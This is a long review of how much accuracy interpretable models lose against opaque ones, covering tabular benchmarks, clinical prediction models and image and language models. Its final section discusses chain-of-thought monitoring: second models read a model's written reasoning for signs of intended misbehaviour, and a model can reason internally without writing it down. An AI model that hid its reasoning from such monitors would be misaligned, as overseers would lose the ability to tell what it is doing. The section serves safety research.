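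A pair term for weight and colour would correct this. If clarity also multiplies the price, pair terms cannot fully capture the combined effect of all three. The analyst could instead predict the logarithm of the price. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the three effects add and the model needs no pair terms. *TabArena* uses the columns as given and acknowledges as a limitation that better columns could change the ranking. Some of the gaps in the list may therefore be between an automatic method and a readable model whose columns no analyst has improved.

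In an extreme case from the artificial tests in Neuralk-AI's report, the outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of eight yes/no inputs are "yes", with 5% of the answers flipped. Knowing one or two of the inputs leaves the chances at 50–50, so every curve and pair plot in an EBM would be flat, and the model would do no better than chance. Seldon reached the highest possible accuracy, 95.4%. Kumo-Tabular reached only 67.4%, and most of the other networks tested did worse, between 50.8% and 63.3%. A model can evidently rank near the top of the list without finding patterns of this sort, which suggests that they are rare or unimportant in the list's 51 tables.

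Whether a sum of curves works also depends on what the columns contain. A column such as "months since the last missed payment" already summarises the past in a way that helps predict the outcome, as most columns in the FICO contest did. In the table about drug molecules, about a thousand columns record only whether some chemical feature is present. The outcome depends on how those features occur together, and the EBM is well behind the neural network. Even if the EBM had matched it, a chemist could hardly have read a thousand effects.

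A team can check these conditions on its own data before choosing a model. It can fit a linear model, then an EBM with single curves only, then one with pairs, then boosted trees and a pretrained network, measuring each model's error on held-out rows. If the error stops falling after the EBM with single curves, that model is enough. If the error falls again only with the boosted trees or the network, the team knows how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model, and can look for better columns before accepting that loss.

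The pretrained networks may also be weaker on noisy data. When Cheng and colleagues generate artificial tables for training, they discard those with a nearly unpredictable outcome. They warn that their network might therefore do worse on real tables with weak signals, though they have not measured this. Neuralk-AI also discards unpredictable tables. Arrest and loan default are roughly this kind of hard-to-predict outcome, so the networks' average lead could overstate their lead on the problems where Rudin would require interpretable models.

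Their lead shrinks on *Beyond IID*, a more varied set of tables, some of which test models on later periods or on new groups of people. According to Cheng and colleagues, Kumo-Tabular is 279 points ahead of tuned and ensembled LightGBM on this set, which implies a win rate of 83%, compared with 96% on *TabArena*. The list doesn't include the readable model, EBM, so we can't tell from it whether EBM also gets closer to the leader.

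### Comparisons with more interpretable methods

*TabArena* includes few interpretable models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tables. They trained and tested models 68,500 times, or about 245 times for each model on each table, so that poorly chosen settings would not decide the result. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

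That conclusion fits the 2025 results above, in which the EBM and boosted trees are close. It is weaker evidence about how interpretable and opaque models compare now, because the study came out before the pretrained networks that lead the October 2026 list. "No strict trade-off" also means only that choosing an interpretable model doesn't always reduce accuracy, and a single table on which an additive model is the most accurate is enough to support that. A lender can't learn from it how often, or by how much, the choice will reduce accuracy.

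Billa and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Such a study can help a team choose an interpretable method for its kind of table, such as an additive model where a small tree would do worse. But it included no opaque models, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models. An EBM that beats the 15 other interpretable methods on a table might still lose to a boosted ensemble by a wide margin.

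### Hybrids

Some developers try to keep the accuracy of a pretrained network while making part of its calculation readable. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that pretrained networks with different designs all end their calculations in a similar and fairly simple way, by comparing the new row with the known rows and relying on those most like it.

KernelICL, a hybrid from 2026, makes that last step explicit. It starts from TabICL, a pretrained network for tables, and computes each prediction as a weighted average of known outcomes:

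prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and the weights w sum to 1. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%. On 55 datasets, KernelICL's performance was within 0.2% of TabICL's, so making the last step readable barely affected performance.

A rejected applicant could thus learn which past borrowers counted against her, and by how much, and object if one of those records was wrong. But KernelICL's network measures how similar borrowers are by first turning each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that people can't interpret. So she couldn't find out why one borrower with a similar income got a weight of 0.5 and another got almost none, or whether the embedding reflected something like race.

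Other hybrids use the network to produce a small linear formula for each new row. That formula computes the prediction, so its coefficients describe the actual calculation, whereas LIME's describe an approximation fitted afterwards. A loan applicant can see, for example, that her debts added 12 points to her risk. But the next applicant gets a different formula, and nobody can see how the network chose either one. To learn how the bank treats debt in general, a regulator would have to collect thousands of formulas and look for patterns, which is close to testing the system from outside.

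Another approach uses a small decision tree that answers the cases for which it is reliable and defers the others to a further stage, as in the Multistage Defer Trees of Heile and colleagues (2026). If every stage is a small tree, a person can trace any prediction, though the rule for the hardest cases includes all the earlier reasons for deferring them. If the final stage is a black box, a person can trace only the predictions made by the earlier trees.

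Suppose a decision tree handles 80% of applicants as accurately as a neural network would, and the network handles the other 20%. The combined system is as accurate as the network alone, and four in five applicants can get a full explanation of the decision. But the network gets the hard cases, where people probably most want to check the reasoning, and nobody can check the network's reasoning. A bank could instead send those applicants to a loan officer.

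A regulator can read the rule an EBM applies to everyone, but can't do this with any of the hybrids that keep a neural network. Those hybrids may still be enough for an applicant who only wants to contest her own result. A leaderboard with an inspectability column would have to record which of these uses a model supports, because a single "interpretable" mark would rate KernelICL and a ten-line rule the same.

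The networks also vary in openness. Anyone can download Seldon after accepting its licence, which limits use to research and evaluation. Its owner sells access to a stronger version, Seldon+, but does not publish its design, so Seldon+ is a black box in both of Rudin's senses.

### What would settle the question

A better test would compare the leading models of late 2026 with the best readable model on each table, and report the differences in units users care about, such as AUC or dollars. The organisers should choose the tables in advance and group them by how noisy the outcomes are and whether the columns mean something to people in the field. They could start by adding the EBM to *Beyond IID*, which would also test it on new periods and new groups.

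Analysts should have a fixed number of hours to improve the columns for each model, since Rudin's method relies on that work and *TabArena* leaves it out. The opaque models should get the same hours and the same columns. If both kinds improve equally, the work helps but doesn't give readable models an advantage.

The test also needs large tables. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an EBM's AUC is at most 0.01 below the best network's, with a 5% risk of a false pass and an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equal. On loans like those in credit-g, where 30% of borrowers are bad risks and the AUC is about 0.79, the test needs roughly 3,500 borrowers if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, and about 7,000 if the correlation is 0.8. Credit-g has 1,000 borrowers, and repeating the splits doesn't add any.

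If the EBM passed on most of the noisy tables, Rudin's conditional ban would apply there without any noticeable loss of accuracy for borrowers or defendants. If the EBM fell short by 0.02 or 0.03, which is possible given the rise in improvability since 2025, her rule would permit the network, and a lender who wanted a readable model would have to argue that readability justified the extra errors.

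## Can interpretable models match opaque ones in clinical prediction?

In the 1990s, medical researchers building models to predict which pneumonia patients would die faced a choice like the lender's. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. A neural network scored best, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. People usually cite the case as a lesson about safety, but the researchers also measured the accuracy gap, which was smaller than the usual account suggests.

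### How much better was the neural network?

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on 9,847 patients from 78 US hospitals and tested them on another 4,352. The models included logistic regression, a set of learned if-then rules and a neural network with about 600 weights. To match the decision doctors had to make, the researchers measured the death rate among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the 30% of patients rated safest died, compared with 11% of the whole test group.

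For every share of patients from 10% to 60%, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. A one-point difference is large when the error rate is only 1.5%, but the differences could have been due to chance. The network did best when it picked the safest 20%, about 870 patients, of whom only two died. Even there, its lead over the learned rules wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). Cooper and colleagues estimated that a later study would need an average of about 450,000 patients to distinguish one of the other models from logistic regression.

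The network's lead looks much larger on a second set of records. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. The models predicted a wider range of bad outcomes, including death within 30 days, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had such an outcome.

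| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network, trained on extra outcomes | 0.863 |
| Neural network, standard | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes, best version | 0.854 |
| Learned rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

The winning entry averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each. During training, each network also had to predict facts such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, which helped it learn the characteristics of very sick patients.

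People usually quote the gap between the first and last rows, 0.86 against 0.77. But logistic regression reached 0.829 when trained on only 800 of the patients, and its AUC fell when it was trained on all 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suspect that its method of choosing variables caused the drop. The learned rules came within 0.012 of the best network, and simple Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each finding as if the findings were independent, came within 0.009. With only 79 bad outcomes, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so neither difference means much. Anyone who wanted a readable model could have had one with little or no loss of accuracy, but not the logistic regression trained on all 1,601 patients.

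### The rule about asthma

The asthma pattern that London discusses appeared in a learned rule that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule looked like a mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, some of them from the original team, explains that the pattern was real, because asthmatics had usually gone straight to intensive care and died less often as a result. The models had data on who had asthma and who survived, but not on how hospitals had treated them.

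A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but only as one negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

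The rules that exposed the problem were nearly as accurate as the network on the second dataset, although the story is sometimes told as a choice between accuracy and safety. The team lacked a method that doctors could both read and correct, and that used continuous measurements well.

### An additive model on the same patients

Caruana and colleagues applied an early form of the explainable boosting machine to the 14,199 patients from the 1997 study, keeping the original split between training and test patients. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of leaving. This dataset had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 inputs.

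| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model, curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions ranked first on pneumonia and tied with boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the old network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia patients, which would put it level with the additive model.

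Logistic regression scored lower partly because the doctors had cut each of its input measurements into ranges, so that patients aged 68 and 69 fell into different age groups. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, which is most of the gap between the two methods. That drop is unrelated to whether a person can read the model.

Like the old models, the new one associated asthma with lower risk. This time the effect appeared as one of 56 plots, 46 for single inputs and ten for pairs, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. In an invented example, an asthmatic patient's contributions add up to −2.2, a risk of 10%, and asthma supplies −0.3. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.9 and the risk to 13%. Redrawing it at +0.5 raises the total to −1.4 and the risk to 20%. The records don't show which figure is right, because hospitals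 almost never left asthmatics without intensive treatment, so the doctor has to rely on her own knowledge of the disease.

Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect, because wheezing is also an input and many people who wheeze have asthma. In other plots, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The plot for heart rate had an odd shape because the hospitals' database had stored every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning normal.

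These repairs would probably lower a model's benchmark score. Asthmatics died less often in both the training and test records, so a model corrected to give them a higher risk will rate some survivors as higher risk than patients who died. The corrected model is safer to use, but its AUC falls slightly, so a leaderboard based on old records would place the dangerous version first.

The additive model stayed accurate on the readmission data, but it was much harder to check. It has 4,456 terms, too many for a doctor to search for another misleading one like asthma. Caruana and colleagues instead list the terms that matter most for each patient. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, and another with almost the same risk had received large doses of several cancer drugs. Such a list helps a doctor understand a single prediction, but someone would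 notice a misleading term only if they happened to look at the list for a patient it affected.

Caruana (2017) was stricter than Rudin, whose ban would permit an opaque model if no interpretable one performed nearly as well. Caruana said that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### Seventy-one comparisons

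The 2015 comparison covered only pneumonia, and the researchers who ran it had developed the winning method. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both logistic regression and machine learning on clinical data. The studies ranged from 72 patients to nearly four million, with a median of 1,250. Fifty-eight of them reported usable AUCs, which gave 282 comparisons.

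The reviewers checked every comparison for five kinds of unfairness. For instance, some researchers had given the two models different inputs or had used the test patients to choose a model's settings. Logistic regression and machine learning did equally well on average in the 145 comparisons without any of these problems, while machine learning did clearly better in the other 137.

The review measures differences on the scale ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), because an AUC can't go above 1. In the unfair comparisons, machine learning scored 0.34 higher than logistic regression on this scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85. In the fair ones, the difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, that interval would correspond to an AUC between 0.77 and 0.83 for machine learning. The review is therefore good evidence against a large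 average advantage for machine learning, but it can't exclude one of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUC.

The review's comparison also differs slightly from one between interpretable and opaque models. Thirty of the studies included single decision trees, which the reviewers counted as machine learning although people can often read them. The trees did worse than the other methods, so opaque models alone might have come out a little ahead. But logistic regression may not have been at its best either, because 63 of the 71 studies don't report whether it allowed for interactions between inputs. Nearly all the neural networks were small, and every study predates the pretrained networks that now lead the rankings for tabular data.

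A later study of stroke patients is typical of the evidence. In *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020) used seven facts about each patient, such as age and the severity of the stroke, to predict who would be disabled or dead after three months. Logistic regression and a neural network each had an AUC of 0.83, and boosted trees had 0.81. With only seven inputs, a complex model has little extra to learn. The study also had only 314 patients, so each test group contained about 63, of whom about 18 had a bad outcome. Repeating the split into training and test groups 50 times made the averages more stable but added no patients, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.02 in AUC.

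### More recent evidence

Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025), infectious disease specialists in Genoa, write in *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* about patients in septic shock, who need drugs before the laboratory can identify the microbe. If a patient already carries a resistant strain of *Klebsiella*, doctors can use a logistic regression score to estimate the risk that it will cause a bloodstream infection. Being in intensive care multiplies the odds by 1.65, and each additional part of the body where the bacteria live multiplies them by 3.37. A patient in intensive care with two additional sites has about 19 times the odds of a carrier with neither risk factor (1.65 × 3.37 × 3.37). A doctor can work this out at the bedside and judge whether it makes sense.

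The specialists had expected large, complex models to outperform such scores, but say that they often haven't. In one of their examples, researchers trained a deep neural network to recognise *Candida*, a fungus, among more than 12,000 bloodstream infections. It detected 70% of the fungal cases and correctly ruled out the fungus in 58% of the others, which is about as well as older models do using known risk factors. Only 16% of the patients it flagged had the fungus.

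Giacobbe and colleagues attribute this finding to the data. Records on many thousands of patients consist largely of billing codes and routine blood tests, whereas in a small study somebody can read each chart and note details such as which patients have a catheter. If this explanation is right, the finding may not last, because software that extracts such details from doctors' notes could give complex models the inputs they have lacked. The same inputs might also improve an interpretable model. Giacobbe and colleagues also mention a study of urinary infections in which machine learning predicted resistance to four antibiotics better than logistic regression did. Their article is a perspective rather than a systematic review, and it mostly compares results from different groups of patients, which is weaker evidence than testing two models on the same patients.

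Other recent studies are too poor to settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of muscle stiffness after strokes and other damage to the nervous system. The reported accuracies ran from 74% to 96%. All 22 studies had a high risk of bias, 16 had fewer than 60 participants, and none included external validation, which tests a model on patients from other places or times. In Christodoulou's review, the comparisons that favoured machine learning were the flawed ones, so a high accuracy in a study of this kind is weak evidence of what a complex model adds.

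External validation can change a score by more than the choice of model does. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* (Giacobbe, Vena and Bassetti, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts infection with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics. Its AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.859 on a new set of patients. That drop of 0.052 is more than four times the gap between the best neural network and the learned rules for pneumonia.

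The same article covers language models, which some hospitals have begun to connect to patient records. Doctors can ask them which antibiotic to prescribe, but as of mid-2025 the answers varied a good deal and sometimes included invented facts. These results don't show whether a language model that read the whole record would predict deaths better than a points score, because recommending a drug is a different task from estimating a risk. The article advises doctors to prefer an interpretable model whenever it performs very similarly to an opaque one, which is close to Rudin's rule.

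In one intensive care study, an opaque model outperformed an interpretable one. When EL-Manzalawy and colleagues replaced the OASIS points score with 200 decision trees, using the same ten facts about each patient, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The comparison favored the trees, however, because they were trained on that hospital's own patients, while the points were fixed in advance. A fairer comparison would be with a new points score fitted to the same records. FasterRisk, an algorithm from Rudin's group, produces scores of this kind.

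### What a small gap means for patients

Many of these gaps are around 0.01 in AUC, and it is hard to say from that number whether anyone would be harmed. AUC covers every possible cut-off, while a hospital uses one. Net benefit is a measure that starts from the hospital's cut-off:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of sick patients the model flags, and FP (false positives) is the number it flags who aren't sick. The cut-off p is the risk at which doctors would start treatment. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. One ninth is the value of p/(1 − p) when p is 10%.

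In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, with a cut-off of 10%, an opaque model flags 620 sick patients and 1,900 others, while an interpretable model flags 610 sick patients and 1,880 others.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 620 | 610 |
| False positives | 1,900 | 1,880 |
| Net benefit | 0.0409 | 0.0401 |

For every 10,000 patients, the opaque model finds 10 more sick patients but raises 20 more false alarms. The false alarms offset about 2 of those detections, leaving an advantage of about 8 net true positives.

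At a single hospital, 8 per 10,000 patients may be less than one patient a month. But about 4.1 million Americans a year had pneumonia when Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2005, and 8 per 10,000 of them is roughly 3,200 people. They argued that even small improvements in prediction are worth pursuing when a disease is widespread and expensive.

But an undetected error would also affect patients on that scale. Suppose the opaque model might contain a mistake like the one about asthma, which would deprive 40 patients in every 10,000 of treatment they need. If there is a 20% chance that it contains such a mistake and that only somebody reading the model would have found it, the expected loss is 8 patients, and the advantage is gone. If the chance is 5%, the loss is 2 and the hospital should take the opaque model. In general, inspectability is worth more than the extra accuracy when

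chance of an error that only reading would reveal × patients it would harm > net true positives gained

Being able to inspect a model matters more when the training records reflect past treatment, as they did for pneumonia, and when the model will decide who gets that treatment. It matters less when the model only reads a measurement, or when the hospital follows up its patients closely enough to catch a failure in one group early. The benefit also depends on whether doctors can find mistakes by reading the model, and a readable model with 4,456 terms might not help them much.

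Like AUC, net benefit calculated from old records doesn't account for how treatment affected outcomes. At one cut-off, the 2005 pneumonia network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. At least 114 of the network's 394 had therefore been treated in hospital, and some may have done well because of it, so the records don't show whether the network could have avoided 114 admissions without harming anybody. Cooper and colleagues called their estimate preliminary.

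### What would settle the question

The field first needs a large, fair comparison. Researchers should test an explainable boosting machine, a fitted points score, boosted trees and a pretrained network on the same patients with the same inputs, then repeat the test in hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Doctors should set the cut-off beforehand, and researchers should report net benefit as well as AUC.

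Such a test needs many more patients than most studies have had. In the example above, suppose that in every 10,000 patients the opaque model alone flags 30 sick patients and 210 others, while the readable model alone flags 20 and 190. Researchers would need about 71,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in net benefit. The median study in Christodoulou's review had 1,250.

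The test should also go beyond tables of admission data, because the answer may depend on the kind of record. Doctors already have a short points score for seizure risk, 2HELPS2B, which researchers could compare with a neural network that uses the same recordings of brain activity. For mammograms, they could compare Mirai, a neural network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer, with a simplified version called AsymMirai. AsymMirai bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast, and it can show a radiologist where they are. Because the two models share much of their design, a difference in AUC between them directly measures how much performance the simplification loses. AsymMirai is still only partly interpretable, since a neural network determines what counts as a difference.

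Old records can't show what happens when a model changes the treatment, so the last step would be a trial. Researchers would randomly assign hospitals to use either the opaque model or a readable one that their doctors had first examined and corrected, then count deaths and complications in both groups. They should also list every error the doctors corrected and estimate how many patients each would have harmed. For models like the invented pair, the opaque one would be the better choice if those errors would have harmed fewer than 8 patients in 10,000, but the readable one would be better, despite its lower score, if they would have harmed 40, as in the asthma example.

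## What inspectability costs in image and language models

A single pixel means nothing to a doctor on its own, unlike a column such as age or blood pressure, so an explainable boosting machine with one curve per pixel would not help in reading an X-ray. A readable image model has to produce an intermediate result that a person can understand, then base its answer on that result. AsymMirai does this with differences between the left and right breast. The loss in accuracy depends on how much of the information the network needs can be captured in the intermediate result.

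Rudin expects complex models to perform best on images and language because these problems contain little noise. Yet she has helped build a readable image model that performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. No readable model rivals the most capable language models, often called frontier models. People who want to inspect one usually read the reasoning it writes before its answer.

### Matching the parts of a bird

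Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that names the species of a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images at the time, first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of a few hundred numbers for each of the 49 squares. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. It measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and every square, keeps the smallest, and converts it into a score:

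similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant. If it is 0.0001, a d² of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a d² of 1 gives 0.7. A weighted sum of the similarities decides the species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing matched a prototype wing with a similarity of 4.4. At the starting weight of 1, these matches add 10.9 to the woodpecker's total.

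During training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest square from a real photograph of the same species. A user can therefore look at the picture that each score is based on.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and compared each version with the ordinary network:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
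| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

The average difference is less than one point, but a buyer would compare the best of each kind, and that gap is 2.1 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85% to 87% of the best bird classifiers of the time. But ordinary networks usually improve when combined too, and the combined ProtoPNet has up to 6,000 prototypes to inspect.

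*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on how training turns out. Chen and colleagues found some prototypes that mostly matched background, which their software could remove. Even with a good prototype, the user can see that the network matched one wing to another, but not whether the match was due to the colour, the stripes or the lighting. KernelICL, the hybrid for tables, has the same limitation because a neural network determines what counts as similar.

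### Naming concepts before giving an answer

A concept bottleneck model estimates named features of an image, then uses those estimates to predict the answer. For a knee X-ray, one part of the network estimates ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second part uses only those ten estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. If a radiologist recognizes that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that one value and get a new prediction.

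Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on about 36,000 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of birds, for which the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the models in three ways. In the independent version, the two parts learn separately, and the second learns from the true concept values. In the sequential version, it learns from the first part's estimates. In the joint version, both parts learn together and minimise

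error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

A small λ lets the network bend the concepts if that improves the answer.

| Model | Knee error (root mean squared) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

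On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Radiologists use the bottleneck's ten facts when they grade an X-ray, so the list leaves out little that matters. On bird photographs, the joint model made 24 more mistakes per 1,000 than the ordinary network.

That figure understates the accuracy lost to inspectability, because the bottleneck models learned from concept labels that the ordinary network never received. When Koh and colleagues gave an ordinary network the same labels as an extra training task, its error rate on the bird task fell to 16.2%, and the gap grew to 37 mistakes per 1,000. In the same comparison on the knee task, the two kinds of model perform about equally well.

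The joint model also has a less visible problem, called concept leakage. Suppose two species of gull both have yellow beaks. During training, the network could learn to output a probability of 0.91 for "yellow beak" for one species and 0.97 for the other. A birdwatcher would read both as "yellow beak", but the second part of the network could use the difference to tell the gulls apart. The "yellow beak" value would then carry information about species as well as beak color.

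The independent version can't learn such a code because its second part trains on plain yes/no values. It made 41 more mistakes per 1,000 than the joint version, so some of the joint version's advantage may come from leakage. For birds, Koh and colleagues set λ at only 0.01. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the joint version's concept error was 3.1%, slightly lower than the other two versions' errors.

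*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures leakage on the same bird photographs and adds a training penalty on surplus information in the concepts. It tests the result by replacing the model's estimates with the true values, one group of concepts at a time. Accuracy rose with every group, whereas correcting a leaky model can lower its accuracy by removing the surplus information along with the mistake. The penalised models also had the highest accuracy among the bottleneck models tested, so reducing leakage need not make a bottleneck model less accurate.

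Another recent design replaces the fixed list of concepts with a sentence. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the network describes the picture in words, and a text classifier that never sees the picture names the category. For the 20 categories most often misclassified in each dataset, the experimenters added one typical concept of the correct category to every caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on pictures of flowers, and by 12.2 to 13.8 points across datasets. This is good evidence that the words affect the answer, but it doesn't show how much a human reader could improve accuracy, because the experimenters knew the correct category when they chose which concept to add.

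### Language models built to be read

A hundred attributes can cover much of what a model needs for birds, but nobody could list every concept a language model needs. Guide Labs nevertheless builds language models around labelled concepts. According to its *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model of that name can trace every token (a word or part of a word) to the input text, to concepts a person can understand and to the training data. Users can suppress or strengthen a concept without retraining the model.

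Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and says that it performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data, a phrase that doesn't specify the size of the gap. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased its training computation about a thousandfold. Interpretable models could still be falling behind ordinary ones. If they improved from 45 to 70 on some test while ordinary models improved from 50 to 80, the gap would have doubled from 5 points to 10.

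A discussion post on the forum GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises an objection similar to the leakage problem. As its author understands the design, an ordinary network does most of the computation, and a layer near the end breaks the result down into concepts trained to match human labels. The author worries that the labels might look right without reflecting what drives the model's choices. Users can test this by suppressing a concept and checking whether the output changes as the concept's label implies, and whether anything else changes.

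OpenAI researchers have tried to make a model's whole calculation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, each neuron connects to many others and contributes to many unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training step, about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections.

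They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple skills, meaning the smallest set of neurons and connections that can do the job. One skill is closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed neurons by freezing each at its average value, aiming for a log loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

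The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, a second distinguishes single from double marks, and a later step copies the type of mark to the end of the quotation. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the neurons in the circuits, the model did badly at the tasks, so it did depend on those circuits.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested inside other lists. Because it averages over all the text so far, the researchers suspected that a very long list would dilute the count and make the model produce the wrong bracket. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found this failure by reading the circuit, and the model's average score would not have revealed it.

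Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable ordinary model, both to train and to run. If the ordinary model cost $100,000 to train, the readable sparse model would cost $10 million to $100 million. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the 175 billion weights in GPT-3, from 2020.

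Gao and colleagues say their sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in stronger ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a layer that translates between the two. They then used the sparse model's concepts to change what the ordinary model wrote.

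A circuit's small size is only an indirect sign that people can understand it. Each of three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, even though the team had picked them because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests understanding more directly, by checking whether single weights have a meaning a person can state. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary models. This result supports the method but doesn't reduce its drawbacks.

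### Reading what a frontier model writes

Since nobody can yet build a frontier model this way, developers rely largely on chains of thought. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a chain of thought doesn't have to include everything that affects the answer, so a model can work out part of a problem in its internal numbers without writing about it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. They wrote that a monitor, usually a second language model, can read this reasoning for signs that the first model intends to misbehave, although it will miss some misbehaviour. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, which is how reliably a reader of a model's reasoning and actions can tell what the model is doing.

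In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for it. The company still uses them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds:

- The experimenters change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
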